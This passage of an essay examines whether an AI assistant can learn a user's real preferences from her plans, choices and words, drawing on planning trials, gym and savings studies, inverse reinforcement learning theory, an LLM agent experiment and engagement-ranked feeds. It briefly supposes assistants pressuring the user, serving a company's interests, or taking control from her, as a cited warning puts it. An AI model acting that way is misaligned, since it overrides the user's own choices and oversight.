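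Gollwitzer and Sheeran checked for publication bias in 2006. According to Chou, they compared published studies with the unpublished ones they could find and got almost the same average, 0.65 against 0.67. But researchers may have forgotten their failed experiments or been less willing to share them. In the larger dataset, Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of publication bias, and their two corrections for it gave very different answers. The milder one, trim-and-fill, adds imaginary studies to balance a lopsided pattern in the results. The stricter one averages over many statistical models, including some in which significant results are more likely to be published. The lower figure, a d of 0.15, deserves more weight because trim-and-fill often corrects too little when journals select results for significance. With an effect of that size, about 56 percent of people with a plan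 would do better than the average person without one. The estimate covers all outcomes, so the corrected effect on behaviour alone could be even lower.

The effect researchers find depends on how they measure behaviour, as it does in studies of intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.

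Breitwieser and colleagues found a similar effect in children. Their meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), combined 52 results from 42 studies published up to 2025, with almost 13,000 participants. The average effect was 0.31, on a scale nearly the same as d. It is a registered report, so a journal reviewed the methods before the researchers had their results. This kept them from choosing the analysis with the most flattering result, but it doesn't correct for studies missing from the literature. Plans helped younger children more, and in some analyses they also helped children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder more. These children find self-control hardest, so this is what we would expect if plans make up for difficulty in carrying out intentions. It is less clear why they would benefit most if plans worked by giving people a new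 motive.

The effect also depends on the plan and the person. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. Chou reports that their average effect was 0.43 for plans in a true if-then format and 0.29 for plain schedules. It was 0.45 for plans that people rehearsed and 0.33 for plans they didn't.

### Whether the prompt itself applies pressure

Anyone who asks Ana when she will go to the gym shows that they care whether she goes. The question might therefore give her a new motive to go, which is to avoid disappointing them. Many trials can't rule this out because a researcher asked participants for their plans in person or by telephone.

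The largest trial on voting covered 287,228 people before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked registered Democrats whether they intended to vote, at what time, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 percent among people assigned to these calls and 42.9 percent among those who got no call. Many people never picked up, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points. However, The Behavioral Scientist notes that the trial did not compare these calls with an ordinary reminder call. Some of the increase could come from talking to a campaigner, or from being asked about intentions, which can change behaviour even without a plan.

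A flu vaccination trial deals with the problem much better. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, worked with an American utility company that offered its employees free vaccination at work. They sent letters with the dates and times of the clinics to all 3,272 employees who were 50 or over or had a relevant health condition. One group's letter contained nothing else. A second group's letter also had a space to write the date they planned to go, and a third group's had spaces for a date and a time. The employees didn't know they were in a study, and nobody collected what they wrote. The researchers counted vaccinations from clinic records.

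In the group with the plain letter, 33.1 percent of employees got vaccinated. The prompt for a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), after adjustment for differences such as where people worked. With the prompt for a date alone, the rate was 1.5 points higher than with the plain letter, a difference that could be due to chance.

Almost none of these vaccinations replaced one that the employee would have had elsewhere. The researchers could check this for employees in one of the company's health plans, because they could see insurance claims for vaccinations outside work. In that group, the date-and-time prompt raised vaccination at work by about 6 percentage points, and only half a point of this came from people who would otherwise have gone to a doctor or pharmacy.

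The blank spaces may have put some pressure on employees. They can't have added much to any sense that the company expected people to turn up, because all three groups got a letter from the same campaign. An employee might also have felt bad about missing a time she had written down. That feeling would be a new motive, but it would mostly affect people who wanted the vaccine anyway, since someone who didn't want it could leave the spaces blank.

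The inference from plans to intentions looks sound in this trial, but it applies to few people. Of every 100 employees, about 33 would have got vaccinated without a prompt, and about 4 more did so because of it. The other 63 may not have wanted the vaccine, or may have wanted it but needed more help than a letter with space to write a plan.

Milkman and colleagues found that the prompt for a date and time raised vaccination by 7.9 to 9.5 points, depending on the statistical model, at workplaces where the clinic was open on only one day. Where it was open on several days, the estimates were between 1.7 and 4.3 points and not statistically significant. Employees who forgot a one-day clinic missed their chance, whereas those at the other sites could go the next day. The sites may have differed in other ways, though, and the evidence is weaker because the researchers hadn't predicted this pattern.

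This comparison also weakens the case for asking people to write down a time. Only employees at sites with several clinic days could get the letter that asked for a date alone, since a one-day clinic leaves no date to choose. At those sites, the letter that also asked for a time had an effect only slightly larger, if at all, than the 1.5 points for the date-only letter. Much of the apparent advantage of asking for a time could come from the one-day sites.

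### The gym trial

In 2016, a team of economists tested planning on members of a private gym in a large city in the American Midwest. They emailed a short survey to about 1,200 members, offering $20 to anyone who completed it, and 877 did. Half the members got a form listing the next 13 days and the hours the gym was open. For each day, they ticked the hour they planned to exercise, or "no workout". They could also get calendar invitations for the times they chose. The other half filled in a similar form about the previous two weeks. The gym's computer then recorded who came.

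Members who made plans visited 2.3 times on average over the two weeks, and those who didn't visited 2.6 times. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a useful benefit is unlikely because the 95 percent confidence interval, after adjustment for earlier visits and personal details, excluded an increase of more than 2 percent.

The members seem to have taken the task seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on a day they hadn't. Many also had room to improve, since about 60 percent agreed at least somewhat that they went less than they would like because they didn't set aside time for it. Planning didn't help even these members, or those who had said it might. The comparison group's attendance changed by about as much as that of members who had ignored the email, which suggests that filling in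 the other form didn't hide a benefit of planning by encouraging that group to exercise.

On average, the planners planned 7.0 visits and made 2.3, so they completed about a third of what they planned, slightly less than Ana does. The economists also checked how well plans predicted visits, compared with each member's visits in the two weeks before the survey:

| What the prediction used | Variance explained | Extra visits for each planned visit | Extra visits for each past visit |
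|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 17% | 0.28 | – |
| Past visits | 38% | – | 0.58 |
| Both | 43% | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Each prediction also used details such as age, gender and type of membership, so plans alone explain slightly less than 17 percent. In the last row, if two members had the same record but their plans differed by five visits, their actual visits would differ by about one (5 × 0.19). If they had the same plans but their records differed by five visits, their actual visits would differ by about 2.7 (5 × 0.53).

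As with voting, past behaviour predicted better than what people said. But people who planned more visits than their record suggested were likely to go a little more often, so an assistant that ignored Ana's plans would forecast slightly worse than one that used them. An assistant that assumed people would carry out all their plans would forecast much worse, because it would expect seven visits from people who made two.

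### Why a flu shot may differ from going to the gym

A plan is well suited to helping an employee who wants a flu shot, because the employee has to act only once and can fail simply by forgetting. Gym members are less likely to forget about the gym, but on any given evening they can put off going until tomorrow. A plan may make Tuesday at six o'clock stand out as a time to exercise without making them feel that it is their last chance to go.

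People who exercise regularly may also have routines already. A member who always goes on Mondays will tick Monday on the form, so her plan will predict her visit without having caused it. A plan can also move a visit instead of adding one. Suppose Ana plans to go on Tuesday, and does, but would otherwise have gone on Thursday. The plan worked as the theory predicts, but she still makes two visits in ten evenings.

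When an action is repeated, people also have to decide how often to do it, and they can be too ambitious. A member who ticks seven sessions may not take any one of them very seriously, whereas someone with a single appointment has only that one to remember. The planners came on 35 percent of their first planned days but only 27 percent of their third. That drop fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that people miss a session, realise they won't keep to the plan and give up on the rest.

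Earlier trials show a similar divide. Milne, Orbell and Sheeran (2002) reported one of the most encouraging results for exercise, but they asked people to plan a single session. Two later, larger trials of repeated exercise found no effect, although few people in one engaged with the planning, and the other combined planning with other measures. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports two more trials that found no benefit. Chou puts the average effect in reviews of physical activity at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, well below the 0.59 for health behaviour in the 2006 meta-analysis.

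The gym members ticked boxes in a timetable, so they arguably never made an if-then plan. Plain schedules tend to have smaller effects than if-then plans, which may partly explain the gym result. But the employees in the flu trial wrote down only a date and a time, and the prompt still helped them.

A better objection is that the form dealt with the wrong obstacle. If Ana stays at home because the sofa tempts her, she needs a plan for the temptation, such as "If I start thinking about the sofa, then I will keep walking." Chou describes a 2008 paper in which dieters with this kind of plan for cravings cut their snacking more than dieters with only a goal. Nobody asked the gym members what usually kept them away, so the trial can't show whether such plans would have helped them. An assistant could ask Ana what keeps her away and write a plan to deal with it. In one trial on drinking less alcohol,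 plans supplied by researchers worked about as well as plans people wrote themselves.

### What an assistant could learn from a plan

Suppose the assistant suggests an if-then plan to Ana and watches her next ten evenings. From her statement and two visits, we calculated with Bayes' rule a probability of about 58 percent that she wants to exercise but often fails to go (hypothesis A), rather than that she doesn't want to exercise (hypothesis B). How much the ten evenings should change this probability depends on how plans affect each kind of person. We assumed that without a plan, someone like Ana would go on 40 percent of evenings under A and 10 percent under B.

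| Assumed effect of the plan | Probability of A if she goes four times | Probability of A if she goes twice |
|---|---|---|
| Raises attendance under A to 50%, no effect under B | 96% | 24% |
| No effect under A or B | 97% | 47% |
| Raises attendance under A to 50%, and under B to 30% through pressure | 59% | 21% |

The first two rows differ most when Ana doesn't improve. Two more visits count heavily against A if plans reliably help people who want to exercise, but much less if plans rarely help with repeated exercise, as the gym trial suggests. An assistant whose designers had read only the 2006 meta-analysis might therefore give up on her too soon.

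In the third row, the assistant pesters Ana until she would go on three evenings in ten even if she disliked exercise, so four visits barely change the probability of A. To learn much from an improvement, the assistant has to put little pressure on her, for example by letting her write the plan privately, as the employees in the flu trial did.

Even if Ana goes to the gym more often without any pressure, her extra visits might not show that she wanted to go at the time. If a plan starts an action before people stop to think, she might go on Wednesday because she wanted to on Sunday, despite a real wish to stay at home. But plans don't seem to make people act regardless of what they want. They work best for people who are highly motivated, and Chou reports that several studies found no effect when commitment was weak. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, also look for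 plans that keep people persistent but flexible, which for Ana would mean staying at home when she has a fever. Still, someone can be strongly committed to exercise in general and not want it on a particular evening, so the assistant could ask Ana on her way home from the gym whether she was glad she went.

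## Whether a learner can tell a preference from a mistake

When Ana stays at home on a Wednesday, she may be doing what she prefers or making a mistake she'll regret in the morning. Economists have found choices that people would probably call mistakes, and some of the best evidence comes from gyms, where a computer records every visit.

### Choices that people would disown

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) covers 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members could pay a flat monthly fee or buy a ten-visit pass, which cost $100 at two of the clubs. Those who chose a flat fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them about $17. Four in five would have saved money by paying for each visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

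This is awkward for a learner that relies on choices, because signing the contract was a choice, as was each evening she stayed home. Someone who pays $80 a month needs eight visits to break even, so the learner could infer from her contract that she wants to go about twice a week, but from her visits that once a week is enough.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think members overestimated how often they would go. The 48 health club users they surveyed in a shopping mall expected to make 9.5 visits the following month, on average, while members in the clubs' records averaged 4.2. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, later found the same error within one gym. Its members expected to make an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks if nobody paid them, and those who weren't paid made 7.2.

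Some members may have chosen the flat fee on purpose, because it makes each visit free, which removes one reason to stay at home. But members on expensive monthly contracts let more than two full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership, and paid $187 on average for that time. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people who foresaw their own procrastination would have cancelled within about two weeks on average.

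For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, also published in 2006, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed an account that locked savings away until a date or an amount that the customer chose. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so someone who always kept to her plans had nothing to gain from the lock. Of the 710 randomly chosen clients offered the account, 202 accepted. After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Initial balances were small, so this came to only about $8 per client.

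Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they wanted to stop themselves from spending their savings. But customers also named a purpose for the money, such as school fees or a local festival, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped them save regardless of the lock.

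In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a similar test on social media use. According to the Hamilton Project's brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction* (2026), the researchers gave some of the 1,933 participants a phone function for setting daily time limits on each app. Participants usually couldn't override these limits immediately. The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

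People who could set limits used social media substantially less. The REDEF press report *Economists know how to break your phone addiction* puts the reduction at 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. The payments still had an effect after they ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

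The savers and phone users voluntarily limited choices they expected to make later. The researchers take this as a sign that the later choices would have been mistakes. But choosing to accept a limit can also be a mistake.

### Whether a commitment shows what someone wants

Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering commitment contracts that hardly anyone should want. Their 1,248 participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. At those targets, 64, 49 and 32 percent respectively took the conditional payment. Participants also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times.

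Between 27 and 34 percent took these second contracts, giving up a guaranteed $80 for a payment they would get only if they made fewer than a set number of visits. According to Carrera and colleagues, about half the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Many did so at the same threshold, and a wish for self-control can't explain why someone would commit both to at least 12 visits and to fewer than 12. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since 95 percent of participants answered two arithmetic questions correctly and only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Carrera and colleagues think that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt some pressure to accept them.

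The researchers also told a random group of participants how often they had gone, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. The fuller version of this information reduced demand for the contracts to go more by 8 percentage points. This makes sense, because someone who realises she will often stay at home can see that she may lose the $80. Of the people who took the contract for 12 visits and were held to it, 35 percent missed the target. In *When Commitment Fails*, a savings experiment in which low-income clients chose their own penalties, 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

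Participants may still have had problems of self-control. Carrera and colleagues also asked them how much they would pay to be offered a small reward for each visit. With a reward of $1, they expected to go 12.9 times and so earn about $13, but they valued the offer at $18.30 on average. Social pressure may explain some of the difference, but by a stricter calculation, they still valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78. They apparently wanted an incentive to go. But those who valued such an incentive most were only slightly more likely to take the $80 contracts.

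Ana's assistant should therefore learn less from her buying a commitment device than it did in the calculation with Bayes' rule, where the purchase raised the probability that she wants to exercise from 58 to 89 percent. That calculation assumed that hardly anyone who didn't want to exercise would pay for a commitment device. If 30 percent of these people would sign up for one, and 50 percent of people who do want to exercise would, the probability rises only to 70 percent. The 30 percent may be too high for a contract that fines Ana, since fewer people sign when their own money is at stake.

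### Different explanations for the same evenings

Better experiments would help, but they can't solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't determine her preferences. They describe a person as having a reward function and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions. All her biases and errors belong to the planner. Together they produce a policy, meaning what she does in every situation:

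planner(reward function) = policy

The learner sees a person's policy, which is how they act in each situation, and has to work out both their preferences and how they turn those preferences into actions, including any mistakes they make. This is like trying to find two numbers when we know only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6.

Suppose Ana is rested on two evenings out of ten and tired on the other eight. She goes to the gym when she is rested and stays at home when she is tired. Going takes 3 units of effort on a rested evening and 6 on a tired one, and it brings some benefit later. Here are four explanations:

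| Explanation | How she chooses | What going is really worth to her when rested | When tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a later benefit of 5 | Picks the better option | +2 | −1 |
| Biased, with a later benefit of 10 | Counts later benefits at half their value | +7 | +4 |
| Anti-rational | Always picks the worse option | −2 | +1 |
| Indifferent | Follows a fixed routine | 0 | 0 |

All four make the same predictions about Ana's evenings. The biased Ana stays at home when she is tired because her total is 10 ÷ 2 − 6 = −1, the same as the rational Ana's. But an assistant should let the rational Ana stay at home, help the biased Ana to go, and help the anti-rational Ana to do the opposite of whatever she was about to do.

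Armstrong and Mindermann give a very short proof that Ana's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces her actual behaviour, so the pair fits perfectly.

The possible harm is large. Regret here is the difference between the best result a person could have had and the result she gets. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function. In a single choice between two options, the assistant could limit its regret to half on average by tossing a coin. Without assumptions about how Ana chooses, it can't guarantee a lower regret by watching her.

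More observation can resolve some other ambiguities. If we know that a person always chooses the best option, we can learn more about her preferences by watching her in many environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to observe.

I think we can rule out the anti-rational Ana, because a person who always chose what she liked least would eat food she hated and walk away from her friends. But this relies on an idea of what people generally like, which we didn't get from Ana's behaviour alone. It also doesn't tell us whether Ana is rational or biased, which is what most real arguments about self-control are about.

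### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether a learner could do the same. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

If the shortest program for everything Ana does is 1,000 lines long, a program for any planner and reward function that fit her can't be much shorter, because together they must reproduce her behaviour. Adding a few lines to the 1,000 gives an explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. This explanation is almost as short as possible, and it implies that she never makes a mistake. With a few different lines, the explanation would be that she wants nothing, or that she hates everything she does and always fails to avoid it.

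A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe her errors in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of each effect and how it differs between people. It would also have to define what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

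They can't prove this last step, and present it as a conjecture. It may be wrong, since the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might work by simulating her tastes and biases. But even then, the learner could add a line to that program defining whatever it outputs as what she wants, so the sensible explanation would at best be about as simple as the absurd one.

We also can't use simplicity to decide whether Ana likes or dislikes something. If we reverse every value in her reward function and reverse the planner too, her behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results hold in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Counting the program's running time as well as its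 length doesn't solve the problem either.

### What the ways out assume

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A learner needs such assumptions too. The noisy-choice model supplies one, but it covers only random errors.

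Designers can instead describe a particular bias and estimate it together with the preferences. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 for biases such as hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. In a simple version, Ana divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it happens. With 6 units of effort on a tired Wednesday and 10 units of benefit the next day, going is worth:

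on Wednesday: 10/2 − 6/1 = −1

on Sunday: 10/5 − 6/4 = +0.5

She will book a class on Sunday and then skip it on Wednesday. The rational Ana with a benefit of 5 wouldn't book it, because going is worth −1 to her on both days. A learner that sees Ana's bookings can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which it couldn't do by seeing only how she spends her evenings.

This works only if we have the right list of possible explanations. Ana might also be rational and book on Sunday, then cancel on Wednesday because she had expected to be rested and turned out to be tired. Even if the discounting model fits, we still wouldn't know whether Sunday's ranking or Wednesday's is her real preference. Economists usually choose Sunday's. Carrera and colleagues estimated that their gym members counted later benefits at 55 percent of their value, but believed they would count them at 84 percent. The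 researchers treated the 45 percent that members ignored as a loss, worth about $4.40 a visit.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases rather than specify them in advance. In one approach, the system watches people do tasks whose goals it already knows, learns how they turn goals into actions, and uses this to interpret their behaviour when the goal is unknown. This assumes that people make the same kinds of error in both settings. If Ana plays a computer game about reaching a target, the assistant might learn that she plans only three moves ahead, but this may tell it little about how she behaves when she is tired and near a sofa. The other approach starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit what they do. That rules out the anti-rational Ana, but it could also make the learner too slow to recognise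 a large and regular bias.

The assistant could also use what Ana says as an anchor. If she regularly says on Thursday that she wishes she had gone on Wednesday, the biased explanation looks better than the rational one. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what Ana says is just part of her behaviour. For every explanation in which she reports her wishes correctly, there is another that fits the same behaviour but in which she misreports them. To use her statements, we have to assume they are connected to what she wants.

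This assumption can be quite weak. We could suppose only that when Ana calmly looks back on an evening, she is right more often than wrong about whether she would rather have gone. That would count against the anti-rational explanation, and after enough evenings we could tell in which direction she errs. She wouldn't need to be right about numbers. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study overestimated their visits by more than half, but those who expected to go more often usually did.

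We might learn more about Ana if we could look inside her head as well as watch her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, though her reasoning differs. To tell which reasoning she used, we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and we would have to make further assumptions to work that out.

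### Setting aside suspect choices

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that doesn't require a model of the planner. They compare a person's choices under different conditions, such as when she decides or how someone presents the options. Under their method, one option is better for her than another if she never picks the second when both are available. If her choices conflict, the method leaves the two options unranked, unless there is a good reason to exclude some of those choices.

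The method's result depends almost entirely on which choices we exclude. Suppose Ana picks the gym when she books on Sunday and the sofa when she decides on Wednesday evening. If we count both choices, neither option counts as better for her. The gym counts as better if we exclude Wednesday's choice because she was tired, and the sofa does if we exclude Sunday's because she couldn't feel how tired she would be.

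Bernheim and Rangel's main test is whether the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. We don't have to decide how much people ought to value their lives to say that these visitors didn't want to be hit. The same test would exclude an evening when Ana stayed at home because she had the wrong opening hours.

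It also works reasonably well for the gym contracts. Members who expected nine visits a month and made four misunderstood what they were buying. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the 48 people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go only five times a month, 30 preferred ten-visit passes to a $70 monthly fee. The question was hypothetical, but it suggests that one can check for an error of fact by correcting it and seeing whether the choice changes.

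Ana's tired Wednesdays are harder to classify. She knows when the gym closes, what the class involves and how she will feel tomorrow, and she still stays at home. We can call this a mistake only if we have already decided that her Sunday view counts for more than her Wednesday choice. Allcott and colleagues' estimate for social media depends on a similar decision. If we treated people's choices in the moment as decisive, none of their use would count as a self-control problem, and the estimate would be zero instead of 31 percent.

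Someone has to decide which choices count as mistakes, and the people who build assistants may not be neutral. A gym chain's assistant could treat every evening on the sofa as suspect, while a streaming company's assistant could treat the same evening as Ana's considered choice. Letting Ana decide is better, but her answer may depend on when she is asked. On Sunday she may tell the assistant to ignore Wednesday's choices, and on Wednesday she may tell it to ignore what she said on Sunday. The assistant could ask her at both times and act only on rules she accepts at both.

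### What recent work can recover

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how much we can learn about a reward function if we already know how the person chooses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) answers this for the noisy-choice model in settings where each action affects what happens later. Even with unlimited data, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number assigned to each situation that can change the rewards without changing what the person does.

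For example, suppose we gave Ana 3 extra points whenever she went from tired to rested, and took 3 away whenever she went from rested to tired. She would have to lose the points before she could earn them again, so over a long period they would cancel out whatever she did. She would therefore have no reason to behave differently, and the assistant couldn't tell from her choices whether such points were part of her reward function. (With discounting, the adjustments have to be slightly different, but the argument is the same.)

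Researchers often deal with this by convention, for instance by giving one action a value of zero in every situation. This does no harm if they only want to predict what Ana will do while her circumstances stay the same, but it can mislead them if her circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that a learner can apply what it has learned to a new environment without identifying the whole reward function. The learner must have seen the person in environments that differ enough in how actions lead from one situation to the next. An assistant might learn more from watching Ana before and after she changes jobs than from watching her twice as long in the same job.

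These results assume that the model of how people choose is correct, and a good fit doesn't show that it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, with a suitable reward function, the noisy-choice model can fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. If people don't choose as the model assumes, the reward function that fits their behaviour may not be theirs.

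People's beliefs add to the uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible for an agent in new circumstances when an observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works, rather than looking for one correct explanation. A designer could similarly keep every explanation of Ana's behaviour that seems reasonable and check how each of the assistant's options would turn out under all of them.

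In the table, going to the gym on a tired evening is worth −1 to the rational Ana and +4 to the biased one. If the assistant only maximised expected value, it would make her go whenever it thought there was more than a 20 percent chance that she was biased. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. A reminder is much safer. The rational Ana loses a few seconds reading it, the biased Ana may decide to go, and either can switch it off.

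## What happened when systems learned from words or from choices

A designer who can't observe what Ana really wants can still build two assistants and compare how well they work. The designer could measure how well each assistant predicts what Ana does, how closely it follows what she says she wants, or whether it leaves her better off. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so we need to know what researchers measured before we can tell which position their results support.

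### Predicting choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang made the most direct comparison between words and choices. In the September 2026 version of their paper, 267 people made two sets of 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent saw only the person's first 13 choices, and another saw only the instructions. Both used the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Ellis and Huang then counted how many of the person's second 13 choices each agent predicted correctly.

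| Type of choice | Agent that saw past choices | Agent that saw instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with one clearly better lottery (2) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard, with lotteries of similar value (5) | 69% | 66% |
| Tests of consistency (6) | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 percent of choices correctly, so the instructions added about 6 percentage points and the past choices about 9. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means only one more correct prediction in about 33 choices.

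Two hard choices, or two of the consistency tests, were enough for the agent to match the instructions, without all 13 choices. Two easy choices weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. A simple economic model predicted 75 percent, about as well as the agent that saw past choices. The model describes each person by how much they dislike risk and assumes some randomness in their choices.

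People's own instructions seem to have left things out. An agent that saw only a description Claude wrote from a person's first 13 choices predicted 73 percent of choices, about as many as an agent that saw the 13 choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own instructions. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, but someone who asks for the highest chance of winning hasn't said how much money she would give up for a better chance.

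Claude needed the choices to write its descriptions, so this doesn't show that an assistant could do without them. The quality of the writing also mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 71 percent of its predictions right using its own descriptions and 74 percent using Claude's.

Past choices gave better predictions than the instructions for 46 percent of people and worse predictions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was larger for people who failed the tests of consistency. For example, suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $40. If we cut both chances to a quarter, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, she should still prefer the $30, because the cut reduces the value of both options by the same proportion,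 but many people switch to the $40.

Each person could show up to four inconsistencies of this kind. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

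People were also bad at judging which method suited them. The researchers asked them which of the two agents should choose for them. Of the people for whom one agent did better, 56 percent picked that agent, which isn't clearly better than chance. Most people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their expectations were often wrong. Ana might make the same mistake if the assistant asked her whether to go by her instructions or her record.

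The experiment supports learning from people's choices if the aim is to predict their later choices. That standard favours choices from the start. If someone tells the agent to avoid long shots and then picks one herself, the researchers count her instruction as a bad guide, even if she regrets the pick. The two sets of lotteries also overlapped. Of the 13 pairs in the second set, five were slight variations on pairs in the first, two were earlier pairs with ten times the money at stake, and six were new consistency tests of the same kind as before. An assistant choosing a holiday for Ana can't rely on her having made such similar choices in the past.

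Choosing a lottery also involves no later effort or temptation, so people had little opportunity to act against their intentions. Gym members had plenty of opportunity, and their past visits still predicted better than their plans, but that comparison used the same standard. Ellis and Huang recommend studying cases in which people procrastinate or want to look good. They point out that people's true preferences may be unclear in such cases, which would make it hard to say which agent did better.

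### Feeds ranked by engagement and by wishes

Social media companies have relied on choices at a much larger scale. Their systems predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger on, and treat this engagement as a sign that the user wants to see them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested whether people say they want what such a system shows them.

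The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each one made them, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

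| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier (0.12), but they made people feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the latest tweets. The ranking therefore succeeded in increasing use, but it was barely better than the latest tweets at giving people what they said they wanted, and for politics it was worse.

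The researchers then used people's answers to build a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking, these expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and they left readers happier and less angry.

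The third feed contained less political hostility than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Someone who asks for a calmer feed may therefore get one that mostly just shows her less disagreement.

Milli and colleagues caution that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to include. They also tried using hostility to break ties between tweets with the same score, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, the researchers chose that rule themselves, and no participant had asked for it.

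The study supports learning from what people say, when success is measured by stated satisfaction and reported mood. A feed built from people's answers was bound to do well on satisfaction. It was also likely to do well on mood, because people would rarely ask for more of a tweet that had just upset them. Nobody used that feed, so we can't tell whether people would have kept reading it or looked for something angrier.

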